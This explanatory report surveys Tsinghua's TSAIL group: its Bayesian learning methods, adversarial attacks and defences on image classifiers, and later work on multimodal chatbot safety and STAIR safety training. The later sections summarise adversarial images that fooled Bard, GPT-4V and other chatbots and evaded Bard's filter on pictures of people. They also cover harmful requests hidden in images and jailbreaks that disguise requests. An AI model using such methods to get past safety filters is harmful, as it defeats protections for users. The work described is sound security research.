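# Tsinghua's TSAIL Group: Zhu Jun's Research on Bayesian Learning, Adversarial Robustness and Diffusion Models, and the Companies RealAI and Shengshu

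## The group, its people and its Bayesian machine learning

TSAIL (Tsinghua Statistical Artificial Intelligence and Learning) is a machine learning research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its members work on probabilistic models, the security of AI systems, and software that generates images and video. The best known is Zhu Jun, who publishes as Jun Zhu. Two companies grew out of the group's work. RealAI, founded in 2018, is an AI security firm, and Shengshu Technology, founded in 2023, makes the video generator Vidu.

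The Tsinghua SAIL Group says on its page that it uses statistical inference and large-scale computing to work on problems ranging from text mining to neuroscience. Zhu's part of this work began with Bayesian statistics, years before the group became widely known for its attacks on image classifiers and its diffusion models.

### People

Zhu runs the group with Zhang Bo, who supervised his doctorate. Zhu is listed as "Co-Director" on his Tsinghua University page, and Zhang as director on an old member list there. The university's staff profile *Xiaolin Hu* (2021) also puts both men at the head of the group, which Hu joined in 2009.

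By his own account, Zhu earned his bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees at Tsinghua in 2005, 2007 and 2009, and spent about three of those years at Microsoft Research Asia. He then worked as a postdoctoral researcher with Eric Xing at Carnegie Mellon University, and returned to Tsinghua in September 2011. His list of professional activities at Tsinghua University includes co-founder and chief scientist of RealAI from 2018, and chief scientist of machine learning at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence from 2021. He is also the founder and chief scientist of Shengshu, according to 刘 (2026), in *34亿元！生数科技B+轮融资创纪录*, a news report on the company's funding. A speaker's biography from Tsinghua University (2026) also lists him as associate dean of the university's Wuqiong (AI) College.

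Four of the group's former students appear later in this report. Tian Tian, later of RealAI, worked on crowdsourcing as a graduate student. Dong Yinpeng wrote on attacks against classifiers whose internal workings the attacker cannot see. Pang Tianyu worked mostly on defences, including training classifiers to withstand attack. Bao Fan was first author of Analytic-DPM, a paper on diffusion models that won an Outstanding Paper Award at the 2022 ICLR conference.

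The old member list is undated, but it dates from when Tian was a student and gives a fair picture of the earlier group. Five people on it list topic modelling as their interest, two list RegBayes, the Bayesian method explained below, and nobody lists adversarial robustness. The group soon took up that subject, and Zhu's team won all three tasks of a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences, according to an award citation from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Information Sciences*.

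### Some vocabulary

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. It is usually a photograph with a faint pattern added, in which a person still sees a panda or a stop sign but a classifier does not. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most an attacker may change any pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, no value may change by more than 8 in either direction.

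The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's structure and weights and can calculate which small change to each pixel does the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the structure or weights. One way around this is to build the adversarial example on a different model and then use it on the target. Such examples often work on the target too, a tendency researchers call transferability.

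Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. The figure means little unless the attack is specified, because a weak attack makes any model look robust. The hardest test for a defence is usually an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of that defence.

A diffusion model is a generative model that starts from random noise and makes an image or video by removing the noise in steps.

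### Bayes' rule with an extra term

Bayesian updating starts from a prior, which is the probability an observer assigns to each possible model before seeing data. The likelihood of a model is the probability of the data under that model. Multiplying each model's prior probability by its likelihood, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one, gives the posterior distribution.

Before any flips, a coin is equally likely to be fair or weighted to land heads 80% of the time. The probability of three heads in a row is 0.125 if the coin is fair and 0.512 if it is weighted. After three heads, the posterior probability is therefore about 20% that the coin is fair and 80% that it is weighted.

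In Bayesian inference, a researcher can add knowledge through the prior or the likelihood. *Bayesian Inference with Posterior Regularization and applications to Infinite Latent SVMs* (Zhu, Chen and Xing, 2012) added a third way, which is to place conditions on the posterior itself. Some knowledge is awkward to write as a prior. For instance, a researcher may want the favoured models to separate labelled examples by a wide margin, which depends on the data. Getting priors from experts is also difficult, because people judge simple, low-dimensional distributions well but high-dimensional or skewed ones very badly.

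The method, regularized Bayesian inference or RegBayes, treats updating as an optimisation problem. Among all distributions q over models M, find the one that minimises

KL(q ‖ π) − E_q[log p(D | M)] + U(ξ)

Here π is the prior, D is the data and E_q means the average under q. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are the same. The first term keeps q close to the prior, the second favors models that make the data probable, and the third penalizes the slack variables ξ, which measure how far q may violate each constraint.

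Without the penalty, this is Bayes' rule in another form. Both remaining terms are averages under q, so they combine into one:

E_q[ log( q(M) / (π(M) p(D | M)) ) ]

The product π(M) p(D | M) equals the posterior p(M | D) times p(D), the overall probability of the data. Substituting that in gives

KL(q ‖ p(M | D)) − log p(D)

The second term does not depend on q, so only shrinking the divergence lowers the total. The divergence is zero when q is the ordinary posterior. With the penalty restored, RegBayes searches for a distribution that is close to the ordinary posterior and also satisfies the constraints well. The penalty determines how much closeness to give up for a better fit to the constraints.

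In the coin example, the posterior after three heads implies a 74% chance of heads on the next toss. If a hard constraint caps that chance at 65%, the nearest distribution that complies puts 50% probability on each coin. Under a soft constraint, q could fall anywhere between the 80–20 split and the even one, depending on how steep the penalty is.

Zhu and colleagues proved that when the constraints are on averages, as here, and the penalty is convex, the solution is the prior times the likelihood times one additional exponential factor, rescaled. In the coin example, this factor divides the odds on the weighted coin by about four. After a fourth head, it would have to divide them by about six and a half. With the same likelihood, no prior fixed before the tosses could produce both adjustments.

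RegBayes sometimes hardly differs from ordinary Bayesian inference. If the additional factor depends only on the model, it amounts to a different prior, and RegBayes then covers familiar techniques such as cutting off the tail of a normal distribution. In other cases, changing both the prior and the likelihood would give the same answer. But sometimes no prior and likelihood would produce the RegBayes answer by Bayes' rule, and Zhu and colleagues count this as a gain in flexibility.

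However, a distribution that a researcher has adjusted to suit a task no longer simply reflects what the evidence supports. The paper warns that RegBayes might produce inconsistent posteriors, which fail to converge on the truth as data accumulate, and leaves the analysis to later work. The theorem also applies less widely in practice, because most models of interest need approximations that break the convexity it relies on. It then covers only parts of the problem, which an algorithm solves in turn.

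### MedLDA: topics that know about the labels

The best illustration of RegBayes is MedLDA, which dates from 2009, when Zhu was at Carnegie Mellon. The later RegBayes paper treats MedLDA as one of the special cases to generalise.

MedLDA builds on latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the standard topic model of the time. In LDA, a topic is a list of probabilities over the vocabulary, and a document is a mixture of topics. To produce each word, the model picks a topic from the document's mixture and then a word from that topic. Fitting LDA to a collection of documents recovers plausible topics from the words alone.

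LDA is fitted without document labels, so its topics may not help predict them. Topics fitted to film reviews, for example, may well separate the reviews by genre, which doesn't help predict their ratings. This limits the obvious method of fitting LDA first and then using each document's topic mixture as input to a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest gap between classes.

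Zhu, Ahmed and Xing (2009), in *MedLDA*, merged the two steps into a single objective. For classification, it is to minimise

L(q) + KL(q(η) ‖ p₀(η)) + C Σ ξ_d

L(q) measures how poorly the topics explain the words. The vector η holds the weights that turn a topic mixture into a score for each class, and p₀ is the prior on those weights. For every document d, the score of the true label must exceed the score of each wrong label by at least 1 − ξ_d, on average under q. The slack ξ_d lets a difficult document fall short of the full margin of 1, and the constant C sets the penalty for this. Increasing C gives more weight to getting the labels right relative to finding topics that describe the text.

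The algorithm repeats three steps. It first updates, for each word in each document, the probabilities of the topics that might have produced it. As in plain LDA, this update depends on the document's current mixture of topics and on how common the word is in each topic. MedLDA adds an adjustment that favours topics that raise the score of the true label relative to the other labels. The adjustment is zero for documents that the classifier already gets right by a sufficient margin. For documents near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, the adjustment is the same for every word, so it shifts the mixture of the whole document. Next, the algorithm holds the mixtures fixed and solves an ordinary support vector machine problem, which existing software can handle. Finally, it re-estimates the topics.

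So a post about ice hockey that the classifier nearly labels as baseball will influence the topics, while a post that is clearly about hockey will not. Over many rounds, the topics shift towards distinctions that matter for the labels.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on film reviews and on 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of online discussion posts. MedLDA did better than topic models trained only to maximise likelihood. They also compared two versions of MedLDA for predicting numerical values such as ratings. The version with the looser tie between topics and predictor did worse, as one would expect if the tie produces the benefit. However, the two versions also use different topic models, so the comparison does not isolate the tie's effect. Training the MedLDA classifier took about as long as fitting plain LDA, because a margin does not require the normalising constant that slows down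 the usual probabilistic supervised topic models.

These were wins over the topic models of 2009. They have no bearing on how MedLDA would fare against a modern neural network.

MedLDA requires the user to choose the number of topics beforehand, a requirement the RegBayes paper set out to remove. The infinite latent support vector machine keeps the margin constraints but replaces the fixed list of topics with an unlimited number of yes-or-no features. Under its prior, called the Indian buffet process, each data point has a finite number of features, α on average, while the total across the data set can grow as more data come in. A second version shares features across several prediction tasks. Zhu and colleagues called their experiments on it preliminary and said only that the results "appear to demonstrate" the merits of both large-margin learning and Bayesian nonparametrics.

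### From topics to neural networks

Deep learning gave researchers new models to apply Bayesian methods to. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. With millions of weights, nobody can compute the posterior distribution exactly, so researchers need software to approximate it. The group developed ZhuSuan, an open-source library for Bayesian deep learning that runs on graphics processors and uses Google's TensorFlow framework.

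A distribution over weights can also help detect adversarial examples, which links the group's Bayesian work to its work on robustness. A user can run the same image through several networks, each with weights drawn from the distribution, and compare their answers. The answers should mostly agree on familiar inputs but may differ on an adversarial example, because it exploits quirks of a particular network, so disagreement can be used to flag a possible attack. "LiBRe: A Practical Bayesian Approach to Adversarial Detection" applies this idea. Deng Zhijie, Zhu and three co-authors presented it in 2021 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

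A detector has a simpler task than a robust classifier because it can reject a suspicious image without identifying what the image shows. But an attacker who knows that the system measures disagreement can search for a change that fools the network and keeps the disagreement low, so this kind of detector needs to be tested against adaptive attacks before anyone relies on it.

This work is old by the field's standards, but the Bayesian research continued. The same publication list includes a faster approximation method for Bayesian deep learning (2022) and a constrained Bayesian approach to predicting on data unlike the training set (2023). More recent evidence is thinner. GESDA's *Jun Zhu* (2025), a short profile, lists probabilistic machine learning and Bayesian methods among Zhu's current interests, but the wording matches Zhu's own page, so it is better evidence of what he says he works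 on than of new results. The 2026 biography from Tsinghua University gives his field simply as machine learning and lists ZhuSuan and Vidu among the projects he has led.

Some of the mathematics carried over to the newer work. Analytic-DPM, Bao's prize-winning paper, uses an exact formula for a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same quantity that RegBayes minimises, to make diffusion models generate images in fewer steps.

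## Attacks and defences for image classifiers, and the 2017 competition

Researchers who propose a defence against adversarial examples usually choose the attacks to test it with, and they may choose weak ones. In 2017 Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research labs, tried to address this with a contest at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference. Independent teams built attacks and defences, and the organisers ran them against each other. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) gives the rules and results.

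### The contest

The competition had three tracks. Entrants in the non-targeted track submitted a program that altered photographs so that unknown classifiers would give any wrong label. In the targeted track, the program had to make the classifiers give one particular wrong label. Entrants in the defence track submitted a classifier.

The organisers ran each attack on 5,000 secret photographs and then ran each defence on the altered images. For each batch of 100 images, they drew ε at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16, on the 0–255 pixel scale. Each program had 500 seconds per batch. Attackers could not query the defences, so they had to rely on transferability. An attack scored a point each time it fooled a defence on an image, and a defence scored a point for each image it classified correctly. The organisers then divided each total by the maximum possible score.

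The table gives the scores behind the Tsinghua team's three wins. The team entered as TSAIL.

| Track | Entries | TSAIL | Second place | Best baseline from the organisers | TSAIL's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted attack | 91 | 78.2% | 77.7% | 34.6% | 13.6% |
| Targeted attack | 65 | 40.2% | 36.9% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Defence | 107 | 95.3% | 92.4% | 77.3% | 11.8% |

The organisers later calculated each entry's worst-case score, meaning its score against its most difficult opponent, but did not use it for ranking. One attack cut the winning classifier's accuracy to 11.8%, while the entry in 24th place never fell below 53.6%, so a worst-case ranking would have had a different winner. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which introduced the method behind the organisers' baseline defence, also describes the winner as very robust on average but not against every attack.

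The authorship of the two papers suggests that the attack came mainly from Zhu's students and the defence mainly from Hu Xiaolin's. Dong Yinpeng is first author of the attack paper and Zhu is its corresponding author. Liao Fangzhou and Liang Ming share first authorship of the defence paper, and Hu's Tsinghua page lists Hu as its corresponding author. Liao and Liang also worked with Hu on lung nodules in medical scans. The division was not strict, since Dong and Pang Tianyu appear on both papers.

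Dong, Pang and a colleague, Du Chao, did nearly as well the following year at GeekPwn, a hacking contest. According to Dong's page at Tsinghua University, they came second in targeted attack and in defence, and third in non-targeted attack.

### The momentum attack

A classifier's loss J(x, y) measures how badly it does on an image x whose true label is y. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient of this loss, which gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter.

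The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses this once:

x* = x + ε · sign(gradient)

Every pixel moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. This assumes that the gradient at the starting point holds all the way, which is often false when ε is large. The iterative version takes T smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

x(t+1) = x(t) + α · sign(gradient at x(t)), with α = ε/T

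It almost always fools the model whose gradients it uses, but its examples transfer less well to other models. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) attributes this to overfitting. According to the paper, different models learn similar boundaries between classes, but each model's boundaries have small irregularities, and an attack that greedily follows one model's gradient tends to exploit them.

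Their remedy, MI-FGSM, borrows momentum from the training of neural networks. The attack keeps a running total g of past gradients, starting from zero, and moves in the direction of the total:

g(t+1) = μ · g(t) + gradient/‖gradient‖₁

x(t+1) = x(t) + α · sign(g(t+1))

The decay factor μ sets how much weight past gradients carry. If μ is 0, this is the plain iterative method, and if μ is 1, all past gradients count equally. Dividing each gradient by ‖·‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, keeps one unusually large gradient from dominating the others.

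For example, if an image has two pixels and μ = 1, ε = 16 and T = 2, each step is 8. If the first gradient is (3, −1) and the second is (−1, −3), dividing each by the sum of its absolute values, 4, gives (0.75, −0.25) and (−0.25, −0.75). Both methods start by raising the first pixel by 8 and lowering the second by 8. The plain iterative method then uses only the second gradient, so it lowers both pixels by 8 and returns the first to its original value. The momentum method uses the sum of the normalised gradients, (0.5, −1), so it raises the first pixel and lowers the second again. The total changes are (+16, −16) for the momentum method and (0, −16) for the plain method.

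Dong and colleagues tested the three methods on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They used only photographs that the classifiers got right to begin with, set ε to 16 and gave the iterative methods ten steps. These are the success rates for examples made on Inception v3, a widely used classifier:

| Model under attack | One step | Iterative | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
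| Inception v3 itself (white-box) | 72.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

Momentum roughly doubled the iterative method's success rate on ordinary models without reducing it in the white-box case. The model in the last row had undergone ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, including some made on other models. MI-FGSM nearly doubled the success rate against that model too, but only from 4.1% to 7.8%.

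Two further measurements fit the overfitting explanation. As the number of steps rose from one to ten, the plain iterative method transferred less well, while MI-FGSM held up. Successive steps of MI-FGSM also pointed in more similar directions than those of the plain method. Dong and colleagues mention a simpler explanation, that steady steps produce a larger total change, which may itself help. In the two-pixel example, the momentum method changes both pixels by the full amount allowed, while the plain method does so for only one. The experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

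The other half of the method is to attack several models at once. Dong and colleagues compare making an adversarial example to training a model, with the models under attack as the training data. More models should then mean better generalisation. Their version averages the logits, the raw class scores that a classifier produces before turning them into probabilities:

l(x) = w₁l₁(x) + … + w_K l_K(x), where the weights add up to 1

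The attack then treats the averaged logits as the output of a single model. Examples made on three ordinary classifiers fooled a fourth, Inception v3, 87.9% of the time. Averaging probabilities instead gave 83.3%, and averaging losses gave 81.9%. When each of the other three ordinary models was held out as the target, averaging logits succeeded between 69.6% and 81.2% of the time.

Against models with ensemble adversarial training, the success rate rose to between 23.3% and 40.3%. There were three such models, and the attack on each was developed using six models that included the other two. The attacker did not have the target's weights, but access to similarly trained models was an advantage.

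For the non-targeted track, the team ran MI-FGSM on eight models, four of them adversarially trained. For the targeted track, the team saw no transfer of targeted examples between models, so it attacked a handful of popular public models directly, in effect assuming that many defenders had built on them. It also replaced the gradient's sign with whole numbers from −2 to 2, so that some pixels could move further than others in a step. The targeted entry won first place, but its 40.2% score is poor evidence that targeted attacks transfer.

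### The guided denoiser

The team's defence cleans each image before classifying it. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) first trained a neural network to predict the adversarial noise and subtract it, using the pixel difference between the cleaned image and the original as the training loss.

This removed much of the noise but hardly helped. In tests that targeted Inception v3 at ε = 16, the average pixel error fell from 0.044 to 0.016, but accuracy also fell, from 14.4% to 13.8%. Liao and colleagues found that the little noise that remained grew from layer to layer of the classifier, and by the top layer it had distorted the features almost as much as the original attack.

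They therefore changed what the denoiser learns to match. If f(x) stands for the classifier's output at a chosen high layer, the new loss is

L = ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖₁

where x is the original image and x̂ the cleaned one. The classifier stays fixed, and the denoiser learns to make its high-level response to the cleaned image resemble its response to the original. One version compares the last convolutional layer, and another compares the logits.

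The logit version raised accuracy on the same test to 69.2%, compared with 58.0% for ensemble adversarial training. On examples made with a different model, it scored 72.2% versus 62.0%. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell only from 76.7% to 76.2%. The denoiser needed 30,000 original photographs for training, while ensemble adversarial training used all 1.2 million. A denoiser trained with Inception v3 protected a ResNet classifier nearly as well as one trained for ResNet.

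The cleaned images contained more pixel noise than the adversarial ones. The denoiser removed some of the attack, but it also added changes that pushed the classifier towards the right answer.

For the contest, the team trained a separate denoiser for each of four classifiers and averaged their logits.

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, then reduced the defence's accuracy to zero at ε = 4, where Liao and colleagues had reported about 75%. The denoiser is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker can compute gradients through the denoiser and classifier together. Athalye and Carlini did this with an existing attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which is the iterative method with a random starting point. They could also make the system give any label they chose, with 100% success.

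The two results are compatible because they assume different attackers. Liao and colleagues called some of their tests white-box, but the attacker in those tests knew the classifier and not the denoiser. They conceded in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the right word. They also argued that defences against black-box attacks matter more in practice, since outsiders rarely have a system's weights.

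Athalye and Carlini reply that a serious attacker would at least consider that a defence might be in place, and that even a black-box attacker may know which kind. This seems right, and the contest supports it. The winning denoiser did well against the typical entry, but an attacker needs only one method that works, and a black-box attack brought the denoiser down to 11.8%.

### Later defences under adaptive attack

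By 2020 most papers on defences included some kind of adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences. Pang was first author of three of the defence papers. All three tests below used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes.

Pang, Zhu and four co-authors proposed a defence that gives each class a fixed point in feature space. Training pulls each image's features towards the point for its class, and the classifier picks the class with the nearest point. Standard attacks did badly against it because the top logit was near 0 and the rest were near −200, a gap so large that the usual loss gives an attacker almost no gradient to follow. Tramèr and colleagues dropped that loss and instead moved each image's features towards the point for a wrong class,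 which reduced accuracy to below 0.5% at ε of about 8.

Another defence, also by Pang and Zhu with co-authors, trains several networks together to assign different probabilities to the wrong classes, so that a single change to an image is less likely to fool them all. The original paper reported 48.4% accuracy at ε of about 2.5. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the paper's attacks had run for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%, running for 250 steps cut it to 10%, and making three attempts per image cut it to 7%. They then added a different kind of attack that starts from a badly distorted image the model misclassifies and works back towards the original. Repeating this a few times reduced accuracy to zero.

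The original tests had included MI-FGSM, but this added little because, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, MI-FGSM is so similar to the plain iterative method and PGD that if one fails, the others probably will too.

The third defence, Mixup Inference, blends each input with other images and averages the classifier's answers. Its reported accuracy was about 57% under an adaptive attack at ε = 8, but this fell to 43.9% when Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in the attack's gradient calculation. The underlying classifier, which had already undergone a form of adversarial training, scored 42.5% without the blending, so nearly all the robustness came from that classifier.

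The other ten defences came from other researchers and fared no better overall, so the weakness was not particular to the Tsinghua group. Tramèr and colleagues criticise how the defences were tested, but they do not call the underlying ideas worthless. Nearly all the defences' authors accepted that the new attacks worked.

### The group's own benchmark

The group had reached a similar view of what works a few months earlier. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2020, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) ran 15 attacks against 16 models, half on CIFAR-10 and half on ImageNet. One co-author worked at RealAI.

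Most earlier papers had reported accuracy at a single budget, but the benchmark plots it across a range of budgets and against the number of steps or queries the attacker gets. The choice of budget can change which defence looks better. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained model TRADES was more accurate than another, PGD-AT, at ε of about 13 but less accurate at about 38.

Adversarial training gave the most robust models. Under the plain iterative attack at ε = 8, TRADES kept 56.8% accuracy and PGD-AT 48.3%, while an undefended network fell to zero. But adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, from 92.6% for the undefended network to 84.9% for TRADES and 87.3% for PGD-AT.

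Pang's ensemble of disagreeing networks had 12.2% accuracy in the same test. The group deserves credit for publishing such a poor result for its own defence. Even that figure probably overstated the ensemble's robustness, since Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy to zero with less than a third of the budget. A benchmark that gives every defence the same attack settings is good for comparisons, but the accuracy it reports is only an upper limit on accuracy against a determined attacker.

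Some defences looked strong only because of the type of attack used to test them. One defence, which adds random noise inside the network, kept 79.7% accuracy against an attacker who estimates gradients by querying the model, because the noise made those estimates inaccurate. The iterative attack with white-box access cut the defence's accuracy to 23.5%.

The benchmark also qualified the group's best-known result. Momentum improved transfer on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, where an undefended network kept 71.5% accuracy against MI-FGSM and 70.3% against the plain iterative attack. Dong and colleagues suggest that larger images give the iterative attack more room to overfit. The difference may also be partly due to the models used to build the examples, which were an ordinary network for ImageNet and mostly TRADES for CIFAR-10.

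### After 2020

Standardised testing has since become easier. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. In a large earlier study, almost every defence had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than its original paper reported. The leaderboard restricts which models can enter, which is sensible if Tramèr and colleagues are right that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. A high ranking is better evidence of robustness than a defence's own paper, but it does not replace testing with an attack built for that defence. The Tsinghua group also continued its own benchmarking in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a collaboration that included researchers from Alibaba.

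MI-FGSM is still a starting point for work on transfer attacks. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) adds an adaptive technique to eight momentum-based attacks, including MI-FGSM, and reports generally higher success rates. The strongest combination builds on NCS, a more recent attack. Its developers believe this combination transfers better than any other optimisation-based attack. This comparison between attacks does not measure progress in defences.

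Dong's publication list, last updated in August 2024, shows that the group's interests have widened. It includes papers on printed patches and textured 3D masks that fool face recognition, tests of the 3D object detectors in self-driving cars, attacks on chatbots that read images, and a classifier built from a diffusion model.

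## Safety of large models and the company RealAI

In 2023 several commercial chatbots began accepting pictures as well as text. Such a system usually has a vision encoder, a neural network that turns the picture into a list of numbers for the language model to use. Vision encoders are vulnerable to adversarial examples, as the classifiers of 2017 were, so the Tsinghua group tested whether commercial chatbots were too.

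### Altered images and commercial chatbots

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, altered 100 photographs from the 2017 competition, within its largest budget, ε = 16. They could not see inside Bard, then Google's chatbot, so they made the altered images on three public vision encoders, using newer methods than MI-FGSM, and relied on transferability. They had each chatbot describe the images. An attack succeeded only if the description got the main object wrong, not just the colour, number or background.

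| Chatbot | Main object wrong, original images | Main object wrong, altered images | Altered images refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | 0% | 22% | 5% |
| Microsoft Bing Chat | 2% | 26% | 30% |
| OpenAI GPT-4V | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| Baidu ERNIE Bot | 4% | 86% | 0% |

With 100 images per system, the gap between Bard and Bing Chat is too small to be good evidence of a real difference, but ERNIE Bot was clearly the weakest. Bing Chat refused nearly a third of the altered images because it detected noise in them. GPT-4V tended to give a vague description instead, and Dong and colleagues think this explains its higher failure rate.

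As in 2017, attacking several models at once worked better than attacking one. In a smaller trial with 20 images, examples made on all three encoders fooled Bard 20% of the time, compared with at most 5% for examples made on a single encoder.

Bard also refused to describe pictures of people. Altered photographs got past this filter in 4% to 38% of cases, depending on how much alteration was allowed and which collection the photographs came from. Dong and colleagues call the filter easy to evade, which fits the top of that range better than the bottom.

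Dong and colleagues presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023. Newer models have since replaced all four systems, so the success rates are of historical interest. According to Tsinghua University's staff profile *Yinpeng DONG*, OpenAI later used the group's attack work to test the robustness of its reasoning model o1.

### MultiTrust

For *MultiTrust*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) put together 32 tasks covering truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy, and ran them on 21 models that accept images, four proprietary and 17 open. Where a task had no single right answer, GPT-4 or another automatic judge often scored the responses. On a sample that people also scored, GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.91 with theirs.

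The main finding was that the open models were much less trustworthy than the best proprietary ones, even though some nearly matched them in general ability. GPT-4V and Claude 3 refused on average to describe 69.5% of pornographic, violent and similar images, while most open models refused none. Trustworthiness and general ability had a correlation of 0.60 across all the models.

MultiTrust also measures whether adding a picture changes how a model handles a text-only task. In one such task, the user asks for private information from earlier in the conversation. LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, refused 51% of these requests with text alone and 26% with an irrelevant picture attached, though such a picture should make no difference. With a relevant picture, it refused 1.5%.

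A comparison of two open models suggests one cause. Both contain Llama 2, a language model that Meta had trained for safety. Llama 2's weights were kept fixed in MiniGPT-4 but trained further on images and text in mPLUG-Owl2. Harmful requests written inside an image succeeded 1.5% of the time against MiniGPT-4 and 34.5% against mPLUG-Owl2. Yet mPLUG-Owl2 was better at identifying risks in pictures, with 81% accuracy against 43%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on images can undo a language model's safety training. The two models also differ in other ways, so the evidence is only suggestive, but it does show that a model can recognise risks and still comply with harmful requests.

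A follow-up benchmark, *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), adds tests of methods for fixing these problems. Open models still trailed proprietary ones, and the correlation between ability and trustworthiness was limited.

### STAIR

Zhang Yichi, joint first author of MultiTrust, later worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Safety alignment usually teaches a model to refuse harmful requests straight away. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *STAIR* that the model learns little more than to open with an apology when a request looks dangerous, and that jailbreaks work by disguising the request. Their method trains the model to write out an analysis of the risks before it answers.

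The first stage teaches the model the format. GPT-4o rewrote the answers to 20,000 prompts, half about safety and half ordinary requests, as titled reasoning steps followed by a final answer. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on these rewritten answers.

The second stage is a tree search. Starting from a prompt, the model writes several possible first steps, then several possible continuations of each, so that the reasoning branches. When a branch reaches a final answer, the model itself rates that answer for helpfulness, H, and safety, S. Both run from −1 to 1, and S is positive for safe answers and negative for unsafe ones. The reward is

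R = S·H + 2S = S(H + 2)

Since H + 2 is never below 1, R always has the same sign as S, so every safe answer gets a higher reward than every unsafe one. Helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers that of an unsafe one. If someone asks for help with a crime, a refusal with S = 1 and H = −0.5 gets a reward of 1.5. Detailed instructions with S = −1 and H = 1 get −3, while vaguer ones with S = −1 and H = −0.5 get −1.5. If the question is harmless and every answer has S = 1, the reward is just H + 2, so the most helpful answer gets the highest reward.

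The search passes each reward back to the steps that led to it, so a step gets a high value if the answers that followed from it tended to be good.

Zhang and colleagues then pair up steps that continue the same reasoning but have clearly different values. They train the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

−log σ( β · [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

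Here w is the better step and l is the worse one. π is the probability the model now gives to a step, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this round of training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from l to w. The improved model then runs a new search, and the cycle repeats three times.

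An optional third stage uses the same search trees to train a separate scoring model. In use, the system generates several candidates, and the scoring model picks the best.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2 7B. The table gives the Llama results. StrongREJECT is a set of harmful prompts. Its score is the average under two jailbreak methods, PAIR and PAP, and ranges from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. WildChat contains harmful requests from real users. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4's, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

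| Training | StrongREJECT | WildChat refusals | AlpacaEval wins | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 0.41 | 47.9% | 25.6% | 85.6% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 0.47 | 50.7% | 9.2% | 72.0% |
| DPO on whole answers | 0.51 | 54.8% | 15.3% | 84.2% |
| SACPO, designed to balance safety and helpfulness | 0.73 | 58.5% | 20.4% | 86.5% |
| Self-Rewarding, where the model rates its own answers | 0.46 | 49.8% | 26.4% | 88.1% |
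| STAIR, first stage only | 0.65 | 50.7% | 31.2% | 86.1% |
| STAIR, after three rounds | 0.88 | 69.9% | 38.7% | 87.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model slightly safer but much less helpful, while STAIR improved both safety and helpfulness. On Qwen, STAIR raised the StrongREJECT score from 0.38 to 0.85, compared with 0.56 for the best baseline. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 20.1% to 26.3%, though the mathematics score fell from 87.5% to 85.8%.

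The comparison with the baselines is not quite even, because GPT-4o, a much stronger model, wrote the reasoning for STAIR's first stage, while the baselines trained on ordinary conversational answers. That stage accounts for about half of Llama's gain on StrongREJECT and three quarters of Qwen's. The rest came from training on the model's own data, and repeating this training mattered most. Llama scored 0.88 after three rounds, but only 0.73 when all the prompts were used in a single round. Training on individual steps instead of whole answers made a smaller difference, raising the score after one round from 0.67 to 0.70.

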